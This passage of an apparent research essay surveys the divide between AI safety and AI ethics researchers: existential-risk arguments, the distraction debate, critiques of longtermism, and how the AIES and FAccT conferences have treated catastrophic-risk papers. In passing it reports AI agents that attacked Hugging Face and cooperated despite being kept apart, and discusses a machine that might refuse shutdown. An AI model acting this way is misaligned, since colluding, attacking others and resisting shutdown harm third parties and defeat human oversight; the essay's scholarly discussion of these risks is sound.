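A researcher who worries about catastrophe can accept nearly all of this, because the danger doesn't depend on the word "AGI". In a FAccT paper, for instance, Chan and colleagues described a gradual loss of control by asking how far systems act without human direction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need to pass the coffee test for AGI. The objection is more serious for a law or contract that uses AGI as a threshold, since whoever writes the definition decides when AI has crossed it.

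The objection in the last row of the table is harder to set aside. Many arguments about existential risk assume that intelligence is only a means to an end, so a very intelligent machine could have a worthless goal. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues pointed out that the ability to judge goals could count as part of intelligence. Under that definition, the paperclip machine might not count as intelligent, but it would be just as dangerous, because it would still be brilliant at everything except choosing goals.

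But they also asked what kind of machine people should want, and one of their suggestions was a machine that can question its goals and perhaps resist them. This conflicts with research on corrigibility, because a machine that could refuse to help a dictator might also refuse to shut down.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues thought the public should have more say in such choices. They argued that openness about how experts define AGI isn't enough, because most people lack the technical knowledge to propose an alternative. They cited a similar problem in climate science, where developed countries supply 89% of government reviews of the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers. They suggested methods such as citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary people debates an issue, rather than a referendum on every question. An assembly could reasonably decide whether a machine should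 be able to disobey, though it couldn't determine whether a particular machine will do so.

### Who gains from warnings about extinction?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also worried about what happens when large corporations are the only ones promoting the idea that AGI will transform everyone's lives. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote an observation, apparently from Schopmans's 2022 AIES paper about experts, that those who stand to gain from government support for AI are especially likely to present AI as inevitable. dblp also lists an AIES 2024 paper by Savannah Thais on the "origins and dangers of AI hype in the research community", so the concern extends beyond companies.

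When a company warns that its product could end the world, it also advertises how powerful the product is, and critics can spread that advertising for free. Raji and colleagues gave the example of Cambridge Analytica, the firm at the centre of the 2018 Facebook scandal, whose product was barely better than chance at predicting people's personality scores. Many people who feared its influence on voters had in effect believed its sales pitch.

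If someone benefits from a claim, that is a good reason to check it, but it doesn't make the claim false. Companies can also have an interest in playing down risks. A company may be happy to discuss a distant superintelligence but reluctant to discuss what its agents did last month. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are, and says that 80 incidents is more than the company had publicly disclosed. If so, OpenAI was understating the evidence for loss of control.

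People who play down the risk of extinction can have interests too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, co-wrote an essay against making that risk a global priority, and Google would presumably prefer to avoid the strict controls that might follow, though that doesn't make the essay wrong either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study didn't try to answer how far particular funding sources encourage hostility between safety and ethics researchers, which they list as an open question.

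### Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harm?

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* sets out the distraction argument at length. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote it in response to a 2023 statement, signed by leading AI scientists and executives, that called preventing extinction from AI a global priority. They argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have limited money. If extinction moves up the list of priorities, other problems, such as surveillance or biased decisions, must move down.

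They compared the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is, so a calculation that includes one can't help set priorities. They thought extinction by a rogue AI was very unlikely, because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Automating all of that would take a long time and give people many chances to intervene. They still supported some research on the subject.

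Unlike the functionality objection, this argument doesn't depend on AI being weak, so the events of 2026 do less damage to it. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote a 2023 article claiming that AI had already achieved the most important parts of AGI.

Others reply that concern about one danger usually increases concern about the rest, as the forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues. Which side is right probably depends on the policy. A law that makes companies report serious incidents could help with both discrimination and loss of control. A ban on releasing powerful models openly might reduce misuse, but Richards and colleagues warned that such limits could hinder rules on transparency or monopolies.

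The best direct evidence is about public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms such as bias, or its benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

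People who read about existential threats became more convinced that AI could cause them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't become consistently less worried about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms. In the third and largest experiment, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

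One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, the existential stories reduced the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no such effect.

These results are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias. They are much weaker evidence about priorities, because a person can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them. Richards and colleagues were mainly concerned with choices like the one a minister faces when there is room for only one AI bill. Five news items are also little exposure compared with years of coverage.

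There is less evidence about governments. The White House and 10 Downing Street were discussing the risk of extinction before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, according to *Big bang, low bar*. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that the UK changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and talk of a threat to humanity. So warnings about existential risk can change policy, which both sides of the argument assume. But a change of approach doesn't show that Britain did less about discrimination than it otherwise would have. Showing that would require comparing budgets, staff and laws before and after 2023, and making a credible estimate of what would have happened without the warnings.

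### Whose catastrophe counts?

Some critics object to the ideas behind the AI safety movement, as well as to the amount of attention extinction gets. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in a 2024 journal article that these ideas descend partly from eugenics. They used the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. In Silva and Oduro's summary of the article, followers of these ideologies promise a paradise built by superintelligent machines and warn that the same machines could destroy everyone. Silva and Oduro think this threat has made believers keener to develop superintelligence first, instead of deterring them.

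The history of an idea can explain who works on it and which questions they neglect, but it can't show whether an AI agent will resist shutdown. The description also fits some researchers much better than others. Maas based his AIES paper on a theory of industrial accidents, and Han and colleagues used game theory; neither approach depends on transhumanism. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who share many of these critics' concerns, warned that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their opponents as more alike than they are.

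Silva and Oduro based their argument on the theorist Sylvia Wynter. She argued that modern Western thought treats the white middle-class man as if he were all of humanity, and defines him partly by contrast with Black and Indigenous people, whom it casts as less than fully human. In Silva and Oduro's view, AI safety researchers inherit this idea when they decide which harms threaten "humanity".

They turned the argument into predictions and said in advance what would count against those predictions, such as papers about racial harm describing it in the language of safety. Only three of 254 race-focused papers described it that way, and no safety paper named Black communities in its title or abstract.

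The gap is real, but the test can't show that Wynter's theory explains it. Silva and Oduro's definitions put discrimination under ethics, so a paper mainly about racism would normally be classed as ethics, whatever its authors thought about catastrophe. Silva and Oduro would answer that they took the definition of safety from the field itself. That is a fair reply, but an ordinary division of labour between two groups of researchers could still produce the same result.

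A similar objection concerns poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes an earlier argument that rich countries' focus on existential risk means "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The paper doesn't dismiss existential risk, and it also finds the usual focus on immediate harms inadequate for the global South. It points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's language models.

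The natural reply is that extinction would kill everyone, so preventing it protects Black people and Kenyans as much as anyone else, but this doesn't settle which harms should come first. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told an interviewer who asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance that once people are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". By that reasoning, preventing extinction would always take priority over preventing harms to only part of humanity.

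Critics of longtermism are right that counting people who might live in the future can make almost any present harm look small. Suppose a project reduces the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With about 8 billion people alive, it would save an average of eight lives, which is not much for a large project. Counting a trillion possible future people adds another 1,000 lives. However, if the chance of extinction from AI is 1%, that is an average of 80 million deaths among people alive today, which is alarming even without counting future generations. Much of the dispute is therefore about how large that chance is.

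The objection is most convincing as a criticism of what company safety frameworks leave out. Companies could cover racial harm and still cover loss of control. Nvidia, the exception mentioned earlier, sends such cases to an independent ethics committee, and Silva and Oduro note that Cohere's framework also covers discriminatory results from ordinary use.

### Positions between the camps

These arguments don't divide neatly into safety and ethics. Raji and colleagues criticised fairness research for the same assumption they found in fears of loss of control. Agüera y Arcas thinks highly of AI's abilities but doesn't favour prioritising extinction risk. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence gets too much attention. "Views on AI Aren't Binary - They're Plural", a one-page abstract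 by Thorin Bristow, Luke Thorburn and Diana Acosta-Navas at AIES 2024, makes a point that Prunkl and Whittlestone had already made about the older labels.

Kasirzadeh's paper "Two types of AI existential risk" offers a way to connect the two sets of concerns. It distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms add up until society can't recover. For example, disinformation might erode trust in government while cyberattacks weaken hospitals and banks, so that society collapses in a later war or pandemic it would otherwise have survived. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say this approach places today's algorithmic bias and a future loss of control on one continuum, along which people lose power and agency.

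If this is right, the distraction argument is much weaker, because work on present harms would also reduce existential risk. But the last step, from a badly weakened society to permanent collapse, is as speculative here as in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram. The approach also may not satisfy Silva and Oduro, because they regard anti-Blackness as catastrophic in itself, whereas on this account racial bias is an existential concern because of what it might lead to.

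Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh made a more modest proposal, which is for the two fields to work on problems they already share. They suggested five:

- What tests prove: ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks don't define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a method for detecting whether a model represents a sentence as true may be picking up something else, such as the word "not".
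- Conflicts between safeguards: making a language model less toxic can bias it against marginalised groups.
- Open models: safety researchers worry mostly about misuse, and ethics researchers about who controls AI and who can afford it.
- Groups of AI systems: systems that are safe individually may still collude or all fail together.
- Races between developers: both fields largely agree that competition weakens precautions, but few papers combine this with work on public oversight.

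The fourth problem was the least studied, covered by only six of the papers that engage with both fields. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates this problem better than the others, because the agents cooperated although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. An ethics researcher could study who was responsible for the harm, and a safety researcher could study how to stop agents from cooperating in this way, without either having to accept the other's view of extinction.

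Sharing problems won't resolve every dispute, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't claim that it would. They deliberately left aside differences in philosophy and funding, and accepted that confrontation may sometimes be more useful than cooperation, such as when a compromise would weaken regulation. Researchers from both fields could work together to estimate the dangers of releasing open models and of restricting them, but a government would still have to decide which dangers it would rather accept.

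## How have reviewers and attendees responded?

AIES and FAccT do not appear to publish their reviews, rejected submissions or acceptance rates by topic, so outsiders can't check directly how reviewers have treated papers on catastrophic risk. The best available evidence is reviewers' public decisions, such as paper awards, and authors' accounts of their reviews. Calls for papers and keynotes are weaker evidence because a few organisers choose them. Signed statements and attendees' posts are weaker still, since the people who sign or post may never have reviewed for either conference.

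### What reviewers have done

AIES does publish yearly totals in its 2025 program guide, which give these acceptance rates:

| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Committee members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 162 | 38% | 44 |
| 2019 | 220 | 32% | 88 |
| 2020 | 211 | 34% | 80 |
| 2021 | 278 | 38% | 93 |
| 2022 | 235 | 34% | 163 |
| 2023 | 237 | 29% | 139 |
| 2024 | 468 | 32% | 219 |
| 2025 | 748 | 32% | 690 |

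The acceptance rate has changed little, but the committee is almost 16 times as large as it was in 2018. It grew from 219 members in 2024 to 690 in 2025, so at least 471 of the 2025 members had not served the year before. The views of the 80 people who chose the 2020 programme, with its cluster of governance papers, are therefore a poor guide to what AIES reviewers think now. AIES's *Keynote Speakers* page for 2026 links to lists of that year's committee members. A researcher could use the lists to check how many members have published on AI safety, but they don't show who reviewed which paper.

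The clearest sign of approval from reviewers is the best-paper award that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh shared in 2018 for their paper on the AI race. In the call for that first AIES meeting, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, the organisers left the choice to the programme committee. But this was only one award, and the paper was about the dangers of racing and of race talk rather than extinction as such. Reviewers that year could also see the authors' names, and both authors worked at well-known Cambridge research centres.

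From 2019, AIES hid authors' names from reviewers, according to the call reproduced in PhilEvents' *CFP*. The governance papers of 2020 are therefore better evidence of how reviewers responded than the award is. Reviewers accepted six of them without being told that they came mostly from Oxford and Cambridge, although some reviewers may have recognised a preprint.

From 2019 to 2023, AIES also asked authors to state their main discipline on the first page. The chairs said in 2021 that this was to help them select reviewers. A paper on alignment theory labelled as computer science probably went mainly to computer scientists, so its acceptance would be weak evidence of what lawyers or sociologists at the conference thought of it.

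Authors have said little about their reviews. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen thanked an anonymous AIES or workshop reviewer, who was at least willing to improve their argument. But authors thank reviewers in published papers, and they have little reason to publicise rejections.

### The FAccT statement

In June 2023, a few weeks after AI scientists and executives published their one-sentence statement on extinction, FAccT's executive committee issued its own statement on AI policy. The committee members were Carlos Castillo, Alexandra Chouldechova, Maria De-Arteaga, Michael Ekstrand and Seth Lazar. More than 250 other people eventually signed the FAccT statement.

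In the five-sentence statement, the signers welcomed "growing calls" to develop and use AI in ways that protect the public interest and fundamental rights. They said their research had long anticipated harm from AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", citing faulty or biased algorithms that deny people life-saving health care and language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation. In their view, the same research has produced ways of designing and auditing AI systems, and of resisting them, that protect human rights, democracy and social justice. They asked for policy based on it and told policymakers to make full use of the tools that already exist for a safer future.

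The statement doesn't mention extinction, catastrophe or loss of control. It also doesn't specify which growing calls the signers meant, so it's unclear whether they were welcoming the extinction statement.

This vagueness probably helped it attract such different signers. They included Timnit Gebru, Abeba Birhane, Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, all known for research on present harms. David Krueger and Andrew Critch, who wrote the ARCHES research agenda on existential safety, also signed, as did Haydn Belfield and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who have worked on existential risk at Cambridge. Other signers were Roman Yampolskiy, who has long argued that people may be unable to control advanced AI, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Alan Chan, whose papers on alignment and AI agents appeared at AIES and FAccT.

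People worried about superintelligence and people who thought it was hype could both sign without accepting each other's priorities. "All levels" of capability includes very advanced systems, while the examples are about existing AI and the remedies are ones that researchers already have. The claim about existing tools is also modest enough for an alignment researcher to accept, because the signers said only that the tools would "help" build a safer future.

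The list is weaker evidence about FAccT's reviewers, because anyone could apparently add a name through a link on the page. The signers include artists and people who gave no affiliation, and two names appear twice. Still, several leading researchers on existential risk signed the statement alongside some of their best-known critics.

Press coverage made the division look sharper. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported on the statement while FAccT was meeting in Chicago, when the statement had just over 150 signatures. The article described the statement as focused on current harm. It contrasted it with the extinction statement and with an earlier open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. That description fits the two examples but leaves out the significance of "all levels" of capability. The article named Gebru and two former White House advisers,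 Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, but none of the existential risk researchers, who may not have signed by then.

Nelson's quoted comments in the same article don't fit the contrast. She said a policy group she belonged to had agreed that both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" needed urgent attention.

### What AIES has asked for

Seth Lazar had also helped chair the AIES programme in 2021, when the chairs named existential risk as a possible topic. The AIES call for papers changes often. The table lists the topics closest to extreme risk.

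| Year | Topics in the call for papers |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Human-level AI; controlling AI; value alignment |
| 2019 | Human-level AI; meaningful human control; value alignment and AI safety |
| 2020 | Control, safety and security; speculative future AI; value alignment |
| 2021 | Existential risks from developing AI; alignment with human values |
| 2022 | Highly advanced or human-level AI; control, safety and security; speculative future AI; value alignment |
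| 2023 | Control, safety and security; value alignment |
| 2024 and 2025 | Governance, regulation, control, safety and security; value alignment |
| 2026 | Control, alignment and scalable oversight; safety in agents and robots; the 2025 topics |

Alignment has been welcome every year, while interest in human-level AI has come and gone. The chairs dropped human-level AI from AIES's 2020 *Call for Papers* and mentioned "AI-hype" in its first sentence. Yet that year's programme had the largest group of papers on governing advanced AI, so the call is a poor guide to what reviewers accept.

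The 2021 invitation was also narrower than it looks, because AIES's *4th AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* lists existential risk as an example of research on the ethics of "existing and feasible AI systems". An author writing about superintelligence would have had to argue that it was feasible.

Human-level AI returned to AIES's *Call for Papers* in 2022, the year AIES published Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper, and disappeared again in 2023. Submissions for 2023 were due by 15 March, before the letter about a pause and the extinction statement, so the second removal is unlikely to have been a reaction to that year's public argument about extinction.

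A simpler explanation is that different people write the call each year. Nobody has chaired the AIES programme twice, and the chairs' interests vary. The 2019 chairs, for example, included Gillian Hadfield, who was working on alignment. AIES's *Call for Papers* for 2024 combined safety with governance and regulation in one item, and the next year's chairs kept the same list.

In 2026, AIES asked for work on "Control, alignment, and scalable oversight of AI systems", all terms from current AI safety research. Under another heading, the chairs invited "Critique, resistance, and refusal", which would suit a paper arguing that people shouldn't build or use some systems at all. The two topics could attract authors with very different views. The list of topics had also grown from 16 to 30, with one topic appearing twice, so the safety topic may reflect a general expansion more than a new interest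 in catastrophic risk.

The 2026 chairs also encouraged papers "grounded in real-world AI deployments and institutional settings". This request favours studies of incidents over accounts of what a future system might do. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two months after the May deadline, so authors cannot submit full papers about the attack to AIES until 2027. Such a paper could discuss loss of control and still meet the request for real cases.

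### On stage and in the audience

AIES opened its first meeting with a panel on superintelligence, but its recent keynotes have covered other subjects. The three in August 2023, listed in dblp's *AIES 2023*, came months after the extinction statement. Annette Zimmermann spoke on making decisions about the pace of AI deployment more democratic, Jamie Morgenstern on learning systems whose data and users' preferences change, and Paola Ricaurte on AI for and by "the majority world". Zimmermann's subject overlaps with the argument for a pause, although her title refers to deploying AI rather than developing it.

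The most direct criticism of the language of safety came from Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher who led the group that drafted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. In the abstract of her 2025 keynote, she warned that AI ethics could disappear from debates about responsible AI. She said researchers first wrote abstract principles and then, in about 2021, turned to technical ways of applying them, which led people to talk about safety instead of ethics, and risk instead of harm. She called this change "worrying" and wanted researchers to ask again why AI ethics matters and what would allow societies to thrive.

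Her abstract doesn't mention extinction, and companies use "safety" for everything from offensive language to bioweapons. She objects that one vocabulary is displacing another, not that catastrophic risk is unreal. The invitation shows that the organisers wanted to hear this view, but not how many attendees shared it.

The same programme included the kind of research that AI safety specialists do. In "Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents", Rauno Arike and colleagues studied whether AI agents depart from the goals people give them. One of those colleagues, Marius Hobbhahn, runs the safety organisation Apollo Research. Laura Fearnley and Ibrahim Habli presented "Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence", whose title suggests a worry that the word "safe" is now used too broadly. Both were posters, but the chairs said that a talk was no more prestigious than a poster, so the format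 isn't evidence that they thought less of the work.

AIES also tried a new format that year. AIhub's *#AIES2025 social media round-up* (2025) describes speakers in a session giving their talks, then discussing common themes before taking questions. One such session, "Alignment with Whom?", included two papers on aligning AI with human values and a critique of using language models as judges. This format could help people from different fields respond to each other's work, though a discussion on stage is brief.

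*What's on the programme at #AIES2026?* (Smith, 2026) lists four keynotes. Sandra Wachter spoke on how geopolitics, deregulation and AI hype threaten human rights, Stefan Larsson on AI in the Nordic public sector, and Irina Shklovski on the limits of responsible AI. Tadayoshi Kohno drew lessons for AI from 25 years of computer security research, the subject closest to misuse. None of the titles is about losing control of AI, although the conference took place three months after the attack on Hugging Face. The organisers may well have invited the speakers before the attack.

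Records of what audiences said are rarer. The best example is still Abel's notes from 2018, which record someone asking the governance speakers about scattered regulation. The question was a practical one about their proposals and didn't challenge their premises, but it can't represent a whole audience.

### A conference for both communities

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in February 2025. It could draw papers on extreme risk away from AIES and FAccT by giving authors a more sympathetic audience. This did not obviously happen in its first year. AIES received 60% more submissions in 2025 than in 2024, and by Silva and Oduro's count, safety's share of the papers at AIES, FAccT and EAAMO was about twice its share over the previous five years. But these conferences might have published more safety papers if IASEAI had not existed, and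 one year is too short to judge.

Roytburg and Miller addressed their study of the divide between safety and ethics to the IASEAI community. They praised the new conference for bringing the two fields together, but noted that its call for papers still tended to put them in separate tracks. They asked for joint tracks, workshops and doctoral programmes in which technical researchers and social scientists have to write together, and for reviewers from both fields to judge the results.

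Mixed panels of reviewers could make it harder for either field to dismiss the other's work without understanding it, but they could also make it harder to publish anything. Roytburg and Miller describe the complaint that focusing on extinction distracts from present harm, and the opposing complaint that ethics researchers' recommendations are too vague for engineers to use. If both kinds of reviewer had a veto, one might reject a paper on extinction as speculative and the other a paper on justice as impractical.

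### Few submissions, many rejections or different words?

AIES and FAccT may publish few papers that are openly about catastrophe because researchers seldom submit them, because reviewers often reject them, or because authors describe the work in other terms. The third explanation has the best evidence, and the first is plausible. Widespread rejection has the least evidence, but it would also be the hardest to see from outside.

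Turner, for example, reframed his research, writing about factory accidents for AIES and about power for a forum. Neither his paper nor Carey's mentions extinction, so a search of the proceedings for that word would miss both, though neither author was necessarily hiding anything.

It would also be unsurprising if few papers on catastrophic risk were submitted. AIES received fewer than 300 papers a year until 2024. If 2% of them had been about catastrophe, that would have been three to six a year, and the usual acceptance rate would have left one or two. Until 2020, AIES also limited the main text to six pages, which is very little space for a step-by-step account of how AI could end civilisation. FAccT's 2019 strategic plan, which excluded purely hypothetical problems, may also have discouraged submissions.

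The argument that reviewers reject research on catastrophic AI risk is based mostly on what some researchers in these communities have published. For example, a reviewer who agreed with Raji and colleagues about fears of losing control of AI might well have rejected a paper based on those fears. But the 2018 award, the 2020 governance papers and Chan and colleagues' FAccT paper show that reviewers have not excluded the subject, although they may have been stricter with it than with others.

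These explanations also affect one another. An author who expects a hostile review may remove the word "extinction" or send the paper elsewhere, even if the reviewers would have been fair. A conference's reputation for rejecting such papers could therefore keep them out even if it rejects few of them.

The organisers of AIES already have some of the data needed to test this. Since 2025, authors have had to register a title, an abstract and one or more subject areas before submitting, according to that year's *Call for Papers*. The chairs could count the abstracts about catastrophe and publish their acceptance rate without identifying anyone. They would need to combine several years, because a low rate in a single year could be due to chance. If authors submitted 16 such papers in a year and reviewers treated them like any others, about five would be accepted at the usual rate, but there would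 be a 7% chance of two or fewer.

Where a preprint exists, a researcher could look for reframing by checking whether the published version dropped mentions of extinction. If it did, the author could say whether a reviewer had asked for the change. If the first draft never mentioned extinction, the author probably chose the framing before any AIES or FAccT reviewer saw the paper.

Neither method would cover people who never submitted, so someone would have to survey safety researchers about whether they had considered AIES or FAccT and why they had decided against it. The survey would need a much better response than Laufer and colleagues got at FAccT.

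A low acceptance rate wouldn't prove that reviewers were hostile to the subject, because the papers might have been weak. To find out why reviewers rejected them, the conferences would have to let someone read a sample of anonymised reviews and record whether reviewers objected to the topic, the evidence or the writing.
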